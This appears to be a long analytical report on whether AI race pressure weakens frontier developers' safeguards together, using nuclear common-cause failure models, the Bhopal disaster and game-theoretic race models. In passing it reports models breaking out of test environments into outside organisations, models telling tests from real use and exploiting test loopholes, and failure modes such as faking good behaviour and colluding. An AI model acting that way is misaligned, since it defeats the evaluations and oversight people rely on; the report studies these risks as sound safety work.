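# Competitive race pressure as a common cause of weakening AI safeguards

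## The claim and the safeguards it concerns

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which the industry calls frontier models. These models write software, answer graduate-level science questions and work through long computer tasks with little supervision. Some of the same abilities could help someone break into a network or make a biological weapon, so developers use several protections at once. They test a model before release, guard it against theft, decide in advance what level of danger would lead them to withhold it, and employ people who can object. Each of these is a safeguard, a measure meant to stop or limit harm from an AI system. Using several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail is called defence in depth.

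One worry about the AI race is that competition between developers weakens all four of these safeguards in the same period. If so, they protect less well than four independent safeguards would, because a single cause affects them all. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The opposing view is that each safeguard depends on different people, budgets and laws, so one can weaken while the others hold. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes defence in depth as "layers of independent safeguards", and the two sides disagree mostly about whether the safeguards are independent.

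### From training to release

A frontier model begins with pretraining, in which software adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a 2024 interview that this stage can take months and tens of thousands of specialised chips (summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*). In the next stage, fine-tuning, people score the model's answers so that it learns which ones they prefer. The model then goes through internal tests and external audits, often with AI safety groups in the United States and Britain. Staff may already be using it by this point. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any the public can use. At release, the developer either offers the model through an online service, perhaps to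 a small group first, or publishes the weights, which it can never recall.

Evaluation tests what a model can do and how it tends to behave. It happens mainly between training and release, though a developer can also test during training and before internal use. Methods include fixed sets of questions, simulated tasks and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers to find weaknesses. Evaluation requires expert labour and computing power, but above all it takes calendar time, because the most informative tests require a nearly finished model.

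Security has to be in place from the first day of training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model outside the developer's monitoring and remove its protections. Security also covers test environments, the closed-off networks in which developers let a model practise hacking. If the isolation fails, a practice attack can reach real systems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed between July and September 2026 that their models had broken into outside organisations, in most cases during a test.

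Security requires computing power and staff. By late November 2026, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. It had also moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving over 100 more. The first group came mostly from the teams that train and run the models, so some of this work was done by people who would otherwise have been building the company's next product.

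A release threshold is the stated level of danger or protection that determines whether a developer may train a model further, use it internally or release it. Developers set these thresholds in published policies called safety frameworks, and twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. The rules vary among the 2025 versions that Bengio and colleagues tabulate. OpenAI must halt further development of a model at its "Critical" level until the protections meet a matching standard. Meta withholds a model that it rates "High" and stops developing one that it rates "Critical". Anthropic uses numbered AI Safety Levels, the third of which brings stricter rules for security and deployment. Frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation or nuclear power, which leaves much to judgement. A threshold places almost no burden on a developer until a model reaches it,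 when the developer has to build more protection or wait.

Oversight staff are the people who can learn of a decision in advance and object to it: safety researchers, internal review panels, and the boards, trusts or ethics committees that some companies have added. They matter at every stage. Their salaries are small compared with the cost of a training run, but a company loses more than those salaries when management listens to them and postpones something.

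Outsiders know little about who makes the final decision to release a model. Bengio and colleagues found little public information on whether companies comply with their own frameworks, no standardised external audits, and no established mechanism for checking a developer's judgement of acceptable risk before release. NVIDIA's framework is unusually specific. It requires a business unit leader to approve a model at the second-highest risk score, and an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee, to approve one at the highest. More often, it seems, technical teams run the tests and the security work, while senior executives decide how much time and money that work gets and whether a bad result stops a launch.

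The release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 fits that description. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, says that members of Anthropic's safety team told Amodei shortly before the launch that the model might help people make biological weapons. Amodei told them to take the time they needed. After nearly a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less powerful than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Under the framework, a bad result would have meant stronger protections or, failing those, a deliberately weakened model or a postponed launch. But the team depended on Amodei for the time to run the tests, and he also controlled the launch date.

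### What counts as race pressure

Race pressure is the loss a developer expects from being later than its rivals, insofar as that loss affects its decisions. A company that spent two more weeks on tests would give up two weeks of sales even if no rival were close. If a rival were about to launch, the company might also permanently lose customers, recruits and investors to that rival, and only this additional loss is race pressure.

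A developer may cut spending on safeguards even when it has no rival. Bengio and colleagues point out that many harms from AI fall on third parties, so a company that pays for prevention bears a cost while other people get much of the benefit. A monopolist would have the same reason to skimp, so if a developer buys fewer tests because they are expensive and somebody else would suffer the harm, race pressure is not the cause.

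Pressure from investors is harder to separate from race pressure. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, described OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 as preparing to sell shares to the public at multi-trillion-dollar valuations that only steadily better models could justify. She also cited a Goldman Sachs estimate of more than $7 trillion in spending on AI over five years. As Mills observes, earning a return on that much money means outpacing competitors, so investor pressure easily turns into race pressure, although a shareholder could in principle demand a product this quarter with no competitor in sight. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, combines the two when he writes of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives".

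Developers can also hurry out of conviction. In the same essay, Amodei says he feels the urgency of AI's medical promise personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Governments have their own reasons for haste. President Trump, for example, has told American developers that "whoever wins AI, wins". A politician's wish to beat China adds to race pressure only if the developer expects to lose something by falling behind.

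Pressure on a developer is also different from the developer's response. When Amodei delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rivals were hurrying out their own models and he was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at over $61 billion. He later called the delay "painful". The evaluation went ahead despite both kinds of pressure, although the delay was short and the result allowed the launch. This is consistent with the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, though one would expect a chief executive to argue this.

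### How close the competition is

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports, citing Epoch, that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median model has stayed on top for about seven weeks. A week of extra testing therefore takes up about a seventh of a typical lead.

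The seven-week figure is per model, and a company can overtake its own model. According to the scores and dates in Epoch's table, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro displaced its GPT-5.4 Pro in April 2026, so OpenAI kept the lead. Some changes of lead are also too small to mean much. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day in February 2026 with scores of 155.6 and 155.9, and each score has an uncertainty range of more than ten points. The figures do show that several models are close to the top at any time.

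They also end in early July, when Epoch AI published them in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Later evidence supports the same conclusion. In September Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second, with Meta third among developers. For the same month, NDTV reported a count of 16 new models from ten Chinese companies and put the American total at 10 to 12 or more, including variants and updates.

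On 30 November 2026, Amodei said that only a few months usually separate the US developers from one another and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story. He was explaining why a six-week training delay at his own company was a real concession, so he had a motive to make the gaps sound small. Still, Epoch AI's measurements support his estimate. They show that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14. On Epoch AI's index, the best models with published weights, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026.

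A narrow gap makes race pressure likely, but the size of the gap is not a measure of how strong that pressure is. Slipping to second place for a month might hurt a company badly, or hardly at all if its customers stay. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, an otherwise critical commentary, thezvi points out that Amodei himself accepts that a developer can set an example on safety from second place.

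### Three statements and the case against them

The claim about racing and safeguards contains three statements, and each needs its own evidence:

- Each of the four safeguards has weakened.
- They weakened in the same period.
- Race pressure caused the weakening.

In this report, a safeguard weakens, or erodes, when it loses strength and so becomes more likely to fail when needed. Showing erosion requires a comparison over time, such as of the days spent on testing, the wording of a threshold, or the number of people entitled to object. An accident alone does not prove erosion, because models can become too capable for a safeguard that has not weakened. Some evidence also points against erosion. In 2025, several developers released models with additional protections because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Thresholds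 are supposed to trigger protections in this way.

The statement about timing requires co-movement, which means that several safeguards weaken, or strengthen, in the same organisation over the same months. If one company shortens its tests in the spring and another loosens its framework a year later, that isn't co-movement, because each company has weakened only one safeguard.

Cause is the hardest of the three to establish. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become more difficult because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Evaluations can therefore become weaker even when nobody has shortened the schedule. Evidence that race pressure was the cause would ideally come from the decisions themselves, such as a launch date moved to get ahead of a rival's or an executive citing a competitor when relaxing a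 rule.

The opposing view is based on differences in how the safeguards work. A developer in a race has a selfish reason to protect its model weights, since theft would give its lead to someone else, and Anthropic's restricted clusters protect its trade secrets as well as the public. Competition could therefore strengthen security while shortening testing. Some safeguards also have a legal basis that a product manager cannot remove. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers to be transparent, and some jurisdictions protect whistleblowers. Mills also reports the argument that possible civil or criminal liability gives companies a reason to make their products safe.

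Competition may even strengthen safeguards, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". In a passage thezvi quotes, Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. He says those companies then take more interest in those practices. This is one executive's account of his own firm's influence, and thezvi adds that racing to set a good example also prompts others to race.

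The effect of race pressure depends largely on how far the safeguards have separate governance, meaning that someone other than the person who sets the launch date controls a safeguard's budget, timing and authority. Where they do, a rival's announcement may not affect them. If a single executive controls the launch date and all four safeguards, having different people run them under that executive offers less protection than those who hold the opposing view assume.

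Bengio and colleagues write that companies may face a trade-off between faster releases and investment in reducing risk. Firms that invest heavily in safety may fall behind those that put speed first, and a developer that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share. They describe these incentives but not how often companies have given in to them. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but they find "limited evidence on their long-term effectiveness" and cite research that found companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. It is hard to show that a safeguard has weakened, or that it has held, if nobody measured how well it worked to begin with. The evidence they reviewed also stops in December 2025, before the test breaches and training pauses of 2026.

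## How one cause can defeat several safeguards

Two safeguards are independent if knowing that one has failed does not change the probability that the other has failed. Nuclear engineers have studied failures that are not independent for about fifty years, because reactors depend on duplicated equipment. Suppose a power station has two emergency diesel generators, each of which fails to start once in a hundred attempts. If the failures are independent, both generators will fail together once in ten thousand attempts. But if a technician made the same disabling mistake when servicing each generator, neither will start when the grid goes down, and the second generator adds no protection.

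### Causes and coupling factors

The joint failure of the two generators would be a common-cause failure. The standard American guide to analysing such events is NUREG/CR-5485, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1998. Under the guide, a common-cause failure occurs when at least two components fail or degrade, they do so close enough in time that the system might not do its job, and a single cause reaches them through something they share, which engineers call a coupling factor. The usual coupling factors are design, hardware, function, installation, maintenance and environment.

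In the generator example, the technician's mistake is the root cause and the shared maintenance is the coupling factor. Better training would make mistakes rarer. Giving each generator its own technician would not, but it would prevent one person's mistake from disabling both generators.

In the claim about AI, race pressure is the root cause, and the coupling factor would be whatever lets it affect all the safeguards at once, such as a shared budget, launch date or executive. A developer can do little about how close its rivals are but more about the coupling, for instance by giving the head of security a budget that doesn't depend on the launch schedule.

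The longer a fault can go unnoticed, the further apart two failures can start and still overlap. If a station tests its generators monthly, a fault from the first week may still be there in the fourth, when the second generator breaks. AI safeguards can stay weak for much longer without anyone noticing. A badly isolated test network harms nobody until a model tries to get out of it, and a loosened release threshold makes no difference until a model reaches it. Two safeguards that weakened months apart can therefore both be weak when a developer needs them.

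If NRC inspectors find a deficiency in how a plant operates that could have affected all the redundant components in a system, analysts raise the probability of common-cause failure in their risk model, even if some of those components still work. According to NRC guidance, that increase is often a substantial part of a deficiency's seriousness. By the same reasoning, if a developer cut its tests short to meet a launch date, that would be a reason to check its security and its thresholds, even if nothing had gone wrong with either.

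A separate NRC report on modelling acknowledges that uncertainties can also lead analysts to overestimate the potential for common-cause failure. According to the report, components with a high potential for it are usually similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Two diesel generators are nearly identical, but a set of biology questions, a locked-down computing cluster, a written rule and a worried employee are so different that a flaw in one would rarely appear in the others. This supports the view that AI safeguards can fail separately. However, they may share management, which is closest to maintenance on the report's list.

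### Measuring dependence

The first large American study of reactor risk, in 1975, included common failures, but critics thought its method for estimating them was very weak. The method set the probability of components failing together midway, on a logarithmic scale, between the values for complete independence and complete dependence. In the same year, the engineer Karl Fleming proposed a simpler approach based on one number, the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failure probability that comes from causes it shares with the others. If a pump fails with probability Q, then βQ of that comes from shared causes and (1 − β)Q from causes that affect the pump alone.

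To estimate beta for pairs of identical components, analysts divide the number of component failures that happened in pairs by the total number of component failures. If plant records showed 90 occasions when only one generator failed and five when both did, ten of the 100 generator failures would be shared, so beta would be 0.1. Generic values that American analysts compiled in the 1980s averaged about 0.1, with diesel generators near 0.05 and the breakers that shut down a reactor near 0.2. Estimates from later data tend to be lower, often a few hundredths.

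Shared failures are rare, so a single plant seldom has enough of them for a reliable estimate. Analysts therefore pool records from many plants and revise their estimates as new data arrive. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) gives such estimates for the NRC, using data through 2020. When there are few records, engineers can use a checklist instead. Under IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, they award points for measures such as physical separation, different designs and staff training, then convert the score into a beta factor, typically between 0.01 and 0.1 for sensors and valves.

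Nobody has comparable records for AI safeguards. Estimating a beta factor would require a record of each time a safeguard was needed, whether it worked, and if not, why it failed. Most of those occasions happen inside companies that do not publish them, and there have been far fewer of them than generator starts. Any beta factor for AI is therefore an assumption, and the figures below show only how much the results depend on it.

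### Four safeguards in numbers

Suppose that evaluation, security, release thresholds and oversight staff each have a 0.1 probability of failing when needed, and that harm occurs only if all four fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of harm is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.0001.

If the beta factor is 0.1, a tenth of each safeguard's failure probability, or 0.01, comes from a shared cause that defeats all four. The remaining 0.09 is independent, and the probability that all four fail for separate reasons is 0.09 to the fourth power, or about 0.00007. Adding the two gives a total probability of about 0.0101. Harm is roughly 100 times more likely than it would be if all the failures were independent, although each safeguard is just as reliable on its own.

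| Number of safeguards | Probability that all fail, if independent | Probability that all fail, with a beta factor of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0181 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0107 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |

Adding safeguards exposed to the same cause soon stops helping, because the probability that all of them fail cannot fall below the 0.01 that the shared cause contributes. Even with a beta factor of only 0.01, the probability that all four fail is about 0.0011, which is 11 times the figure for independent safeguards. Anyone who treats the four as independent therefore has to argue that they share almost no causes of failure, which is a much stronger claim than that different people run them.

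One weakness of the calculation is that Fleming's model assumes a shared cause defeats every safeguard, when in practice it might leave one or two working. Later methods, which the NRC now mostly uses, estimate separately how often two, three or four components fail together. A second weakness, particular to AI, is that the four safeguards are not full substitutes for one another. A release threshold, for example, doesn't stop a thief who has already copied the model's weights. A developer therefore has fewer than four layers against some kinds of harm, and the probability of those harms is higher than these figures whether or not the layers are independent.

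### Constant pressure and changing pressure

Racing can make safeguards more likely to fail together by weakening every safeguard or by making them weak at the same time. These two effects are easy to confuse.

Suppose a race doubles the failure probability of each of four safeguards, from 0.1 to 0.2, and keeps it there. If the failures remain independent, the probability that all four fail rises 16-fold, from 0.0001 to 0.0016. An engineer who accurately measured each safeguard's new failure probability and multiplied the results would get the right answer.

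In the next example, the intensity of the race varies. One sixth of the time, a rival is about to launch something, everyone hurries, and each safeguard fails with probability 0.5. The rest of the time, each fails with probability 0.02. The average is still 0.1 (1/6 × 0.5 + 5/6 × 0.02). But the probability that all four fail is now about 0.0104, nearly all of it from the intense periods, when that probability is 0.5⁴, or 0.0625. An engineer who multiplied the four averages would get 0.0001, which is too low by a factor of about 100.

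Within an intense period, though, one safeguard's failure does not change the 0.5 probability that each of the others will fail. The failures are conditionally independent, meaning that they are independent once the intensity of the race is known. For an observer who does not know the intensity, one failure is evidence of others. Suppose an outsider learns that a company's tests missed something serious. Most failures happen in intense periods, so there is now a five in six chance that the company is in one, and the outsider should raise the probability that its security has also failed from 0.1 to 0.42.

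The changing race and the beta-factor model give nearly the same probability of total failure, but they differ in how often only some safeguards fail. Under the beta-factor model, the shared cause defeats either all four safeguards or none. In the changing race, the most likely result of an intense period is that two safeguards fail and two hold, and all four fail in only one such period in 16. Across all periods, exactly two or three safeguards fail about 11% of the time in the changing race, compared with about 4% under the beta-factor model. So one or two safeguards holding while a company hurries is only weak evidence against a common cause. A safeguard that held through repeated intense periods, or that failed as often in calm periods as in intense ones, would be stronger evidence.

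If racing has weakened every safeguard by a constant amount, adding a fifth that fails with probability 0.2 cuts the risk to a fifth. In the changing race, adding a fifth safeguard exposed to the same pressure only halves the risk, to about 0.005, because it tends to be weak when the others are. Adding a safeguard that fails 10% of the time regardless of the race cuts the risk tenfold, to about 0.001. This is the arithmetical case for governing some safeguards separately, and it holds even if they are no more reliable on average than the ones the developer controls.

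Competition presumably weakens safeguards both constantly and in surges, and the record may not separate the two effects cleanly. If race pressure were intense and never let up, every safeguard would be weak all the time, and the record would not show them weakening and recovering together. The absence of such joint changes is therefore compatible with a race that does no damage and with one that does constant damage.

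### Cheap techniques with the same weaknesses

These calculations all take the safeguards as given, but competition may also affect which ones a developer chooses. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) examined the conditions under which each of seven alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as people intend) would fail. They start from the same arithmetic of independent and shared failures.

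They considered seven conditions, which they call failure modes. One is that developers are unwilling or unable to pay the "safety tax", the cost of making a system safe, which often takes the form of a less capable product. The other six are technical:

- Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour.
- Models collude with one another.
- Narrow training, for example on writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in unrelated areas.
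- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.
- Good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

Their table gives the following picture.

| Technique | How it works | Does unwillingness to pay defeat it? | Technical failure modes that apply, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People score the model's answers | No | 5 |
| AI feedback | A model scores the answers against written principles | No | 6 |
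| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | No | 6 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty | No | 2 |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | Unclear | 5 |
| Iterated amplification | People break hard tasks into easier ones for weaker models, which then learn from the combined result | Yes | 1 |
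| Scientist AI | A new kind of system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | Yes | 0, with 2 unclear |

Companies that are unwilling to pay for safety still have reason to use the cheap techniques. Training on human feedback, for example, makes a model more useful and less likely to insult customers, so a company would do it even if it never considered catastrophe. But the three techniques in the top rows share almost all their technical weaknesses, largely because they all rely on the industry's standard training process. A developer that used all three would therefore get much less protection than three independent layers would provide. The two techniques with the fewest technical weaknesses cost the most, and Dung and Mai think private companies are unlikely to pay for them "due to the risk of falling behind".

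This suggests that a race can also act as a common cause by steering companies towards a set of techniques that would fail together, even if each technique stays as strong as before. A comparison of a company's practices over time would not reveal this, because a company that never adopted Scientist AI has not weakened it. The loss appears only in comparison with what the company might have built under less pressure, which is much harder to document. A sceptic could also fairly reply that Scientist AI might not work at all.

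A race also does not rule out every good combination. Debate and representation engineering have mostly different weaknesses, and Dung and Mai judge the cost of both to be moderate, so they see promise in combining them if they turn out to be compatible. According to the table, both techniques are still vulnerable to dangerous generalisation, and as far as Dung and Mai know, nobody has yet built debate into a leading general-purpose model. They also suggest that publicly funded projects, which do not face the same competition, could develop the expensive techniques.

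The analysis is carefully reasoned but contains no experiments of its own. Dung and Mai call it "highly exploratory and uncertain" and say that their lists of techniques and failure modes are incomplete. Some entries in their table also conflict with the text. In the table, they mark iterated amplification as not prone to early deception or collusion, but in the text they say it may be prone to both. Counting those two would raise its technical weaknesses from one to three, more than representation engineering has, and it would no longer be among the techniques with the fewest. For Scientist AI, they list extreme capabilities as a failure mode in the text but mark it as unclear in the table.

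The larger limitation for the claim about racing is that the paper deliberately leaves out safety evaluations, monitoring and governance controls. It therefore does not assess any of the four safeguards (evaluation, security, release thresholds and oversight staff). It shows how techniques that look different can share weaknesses, but whether these four safeguards do depends on how companies are run.

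### The Bhopal plant in 1984

Several different safeguards were down at once at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, on the night of 2 December 1984. Union Carbide India, a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, ran the factory. Water got into a tank holding about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate and set off a reaction that heated the liquid, and a cloud of poisonous gas drifted over the city. The state government later confirmed 3,787 deaths. Other estimates are several times higher, and hundreds of thousands of people were injured.

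The factory had several systems that should have prevented or limited the release:

- A refrigeration unit was supposed to keep the liquid cold enough to slow any reaction. Managers had shut it down around June 1984.
- A temperature alarm was supposed to warn the operators. With the refrigeration off, the tank was routinely warmer than the alarm's limit, so the alarm was no use.
- A scrubber was supposed to neutralise escaping gas with caustic soda. It was on standby.
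- A flare tower was supposed to burn off gas. It was out of service because workers had removed a corroded section of pipe.
- A spare tank was supposed to be empty so that operators could move liquid into it. It already contained some of the chemical.
- Water sprays were supposed to knock down gas in the open air. They could not reach the top of the stack from which it was escaping.

There were also fewer people to notice the trouble and deal with it. Stuart Diamond, who investigated the accident for *The New York Times*, reported in January 1985 that, according to several employees, the unit had gone from 12 operators per shift to six in 1983. Managers had also cut the night shift's maintenance supervisor position.

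There is good evidence that the factory was under economic pressure. Demand for its pesticides had fallen, it was running far below capacity and losing money, and by 1984 Union Carbide was looking for a buyer. Paul Shrivastava describes this decline in *Bhopal: Anatomy of a Crisis* (1987). The link between that pressure and the failed safeguards varies. It is strongest for the staff cuts and the shutdown of the refrigeration unit, because both were deliberate decisions that reduced running costs. It is weaker for the flare tower, since any factory has to replace corroded pipes, though a bigger maintenance crew might have done it sooner. The scrubber was on standby because the unit was not producing at the time. The sprays, and by most accounts the scrubber and the flare tower too, were too small for a release of this size even in perfect working order, which cuts made in 1983 and 1984 can't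 explain.

Union Carbide has long maintained that a disgruntled worker put the water into the tank on purpose. Others think it came from a routine pipe-washing job in which workers had not sealed off the line. The dispute matters more for assigning blame than for identifying a common cause, because the refrigeration and the flare tower were out of service either way. In 2010 an Indian court convicted seven former managers of the subsidiary of causing death by negligence, a verdict that did not depend on whether they had acted to save money.

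The outages of these systems overlapped long before the water entered the tank. The refrigeration had been off for about five months, and the scrubber and flare tower had been out of service for days or weeks. Switching off the refrigeration also made the alarm useless, so one decision disabled two safeguards. Anyone who had treated the systems as independent would have thought it nearly impossible for all of them to be unavailable on the same night.

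### How defences wear down under cost pressure

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen used Bhopal as an example in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He argued that accidents like it result from pressures to save money and effort, rather than from a coincidence of unrelated errors. In his account, people have some freedom in how they do their jobs, within three limits. The business fails if the work costs too much, the staff cannot keep up if it takes too much effort, and there is an accident if they take too many unsafe shortcuts. Managers push everyone away from the first limit by demanding efficiency, and workers move away from the second by finding easier methods. Both movements bring the organisation closer to an accident. Each step is small and usually seems sensible to the person taking it.

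Rasmussen thought defence in depth had a particular problem, which is that weakening one of a plant's several protections has no visible effect while the others still work. The person who weakened it gets no warning and may conclude that the protection was never necessary. But how safe the decision was depends on what other people have done to the other protections, which the person may not know. So the defences tend to degrade over time when cost pressure dominates, and eventually an ordinary mistake is enough to cause a disaster.

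Race pressure could weaken several safeguards together without anyone deciding to weaken them all. For example, a test team might drop its slowest test because security is tight, while a security team postpones an upgrade because the tests look good. Putting different people in charge of each safeguard does not help much if they are all under the same pressure and each relies on the others. Developers need a safeguard whose strength does not vary with that pressure, and separate management is only one condition for achieving this.

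Rasmussen built his theory largely from accident investigations, so it calls for some caution, because these leave out the many factories that probably run for years with a protection or two out of service and never have a disaster. The theory may also be too general to single out competition. Rasmussen attributed both Bhopal and the 1986 Chernobyl reactor explosion to pressure for cost-effectiveness in a competitive environment, but Chernobyl was a Soviet state power station with no commercial rivals. If defences also wear down without commercial rivals, finding weakened defences at an AI company does not show that a race weakened them.

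The Bhopal factory was a failing business that its owner wanted to leave, and its managers were saving money on something that was losing value. The leading AI developers, by contrast, have been raising and spending enormous sums. A race mainly leaves them short of time, so it probably weakens safeguards that delay a launch, such as long tests and strict thresholds, more than those that money can buy, such as security staff. Cheaper products from other manufacturers did hurt the Bhopal factory's sales, but it had no launch to bring forward, and its managers would not have turned the refrigeration back on if a rival had slowed down. An AI developer under race pressure might well take more time if its rivals did.

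At Bhopal, the operating manual specified a safe temperature for the tank, and anyone could have read the thermometer and seen that the liquid was too warm. AI developers have no equivalent measurement for most of their safeguards. If tests become less thorough or a threshold becomes easier to meet, people inside the company can honestly disagree about whether the safeguards have weakened.

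## Whether racing lowers safety effort

Race pressure can weaken several safeguards at once only if it affects the decisions behind them. Most of those decisions are about how to divide scarce resources: the weeks before a launch, experienced staff and computing power. A developer that uses more of these to get ahead has less left for everything else, including safeguards, unless a share is set aside.

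### Dividing a fixed number of weeks

The following illustrative model uses invented numbers and does not describe any company. Suppose a developer has 100 staff-weeks before its next launch. It divides them between speed, meaning any work that brings the launch forward or improves the product, and the four safeguards: evaluation, security, release thresholds and oversight staff. Weeks spent on a threshold go into building the protections it requires. Weeks spent on oversight include the time product teams need to answer reviewers' objections.

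Each additional week on an activity is worth less than the one before. Testers, for example, find the obvious faults first. One formula with this property is

V = v ln(x₀) + w₁ ln(x₁) + w₂ ln(x₂) + w₃ ln(x₃) + w₄ ln(x₄)

where x₀ is the number of weeks spent on speed, x₁ to x₄ are the weeks spent on the safeguards, and the weights v and w₁ to w₄ show how much the developer cares about each. The developer does best when one more week would be worth the same wherever it went, so that v/x₀ = w₁/x₁ and so on. Each activity therefore gets weeks in proportion to its weight.

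If speed has a weight of 6 and each safeguard has a weight of 1, speed gets 60 weeks and each safeguard gets 10. If a rival is about to launch and this doubles the weight of speed to 12, speed gets 75 weeks and each safeguard gets 6.25. The developer cares about safety as much as before, but it cuts every safeguard by 37.5% because it now puts more value on the speed lost to each week of testing. Other formulas would give unequal cuts, but every safeguard would still lose weeks as long as additional weeks bring diminishing returns.

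The shared pool of weeks is the coupling factor in this example. The model does not cover how often the weakened safeguards would fail together, which the beta factor describes.

Racing leaves some safeguards intact. If an outside rule, such as a legal duty, fixes the amount of evaluation, the developer cannot take weeks from it, and the other three safeguards lose slightly more than they otherwise would. A safeguard also stays intact if it uses a resource that cannot speed up development. Money for guards and locks might qualify, but not if it could otherwise pay for training chips.

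The last exception is security against theft, which protects the developer's own lead. If the developer doubles the weight it gives to both speed and security, it spends more weeks on security and fewer on the other safeguards.

| Situation | Speed | Evaluation | Security | Release thresholds | Oversight staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival close | 60 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Speed worth twice as much | 75 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
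| Speed worth twice as much, evaluation fixed by an outside rule | 72 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Speed and security both worth twice as much | 70.6 | 5.9 | 11.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 |

These results lead to predictions that can be compared with what companies have done:

- Evaluation, release thresholds and oversight staff all cost calendar time, so they should weaken together when a rival's launch is near.
- Security against theft should hold or improve. The isolation of test environments mainly protects outsiders, so it should weaken along with the other safeguards.
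- A safeguard fixed by an outside rule should hold, while the developer economises on whatever the rule leaves out.

Growth makes the predictions harder to test. If the developer expanded from 100 to 160 staff-weeks while the weight it gave to speed doubled, each safeguard would still get 10 weeks. Staff time for safeguards would not fall, but the safeguards might be weaker if the new model needed more testing than the old one. Rising safety budgets at a fast-growing company are therefore weak evidence that race pressure has had no effect.

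Another assumption of the model is that a close rival makes speed more valuable. Whether this is true depends on how developers respond to one another, which economists and others have modeled.

### Models in which racing lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. Enmity, e, ranges from 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins to 1 for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. It corresponds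 roughly to race pressure.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. The cut also adds ε to the probability of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, teams choose complete safety.

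With two teams, enmity (e) of 1, and μ, the importance of capability relative to skimping on precautions, also set to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the probability of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If there are two teams and enmity falls to 0.5, both choose complete safety. Teams also take more precautions when μ is higher, because skimping then has less effect on the outcome.

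Knowing more about rivals can make disaster more likely. If the two teams in the first example know both capabilities, the probability of disaster rises from one half to two thirds. The more capable team always wins, but it takes only as much care over safety as its lead allows, which is the gap in capability divided by e. That would be worrying for an industry where anyone can look up benchmark scores and the leading models are often close in capability.

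*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this finding. Developers who learn that they are far apart compete less, while those who learn that they are close cut corners. The second effect is larger only in highly decisive races, where a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in those races. The lead on Epoch AI's index has changed hands many times since early 2024, so small leads have not been decisive so far, but the final stretch of a race could be different.

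Adding competitors does not always make a race more dangerous. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, more teams always raise the risk if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, or if every team knows all of them. But if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, more teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is more likely to be a highly capable team with no need for shortcuts.

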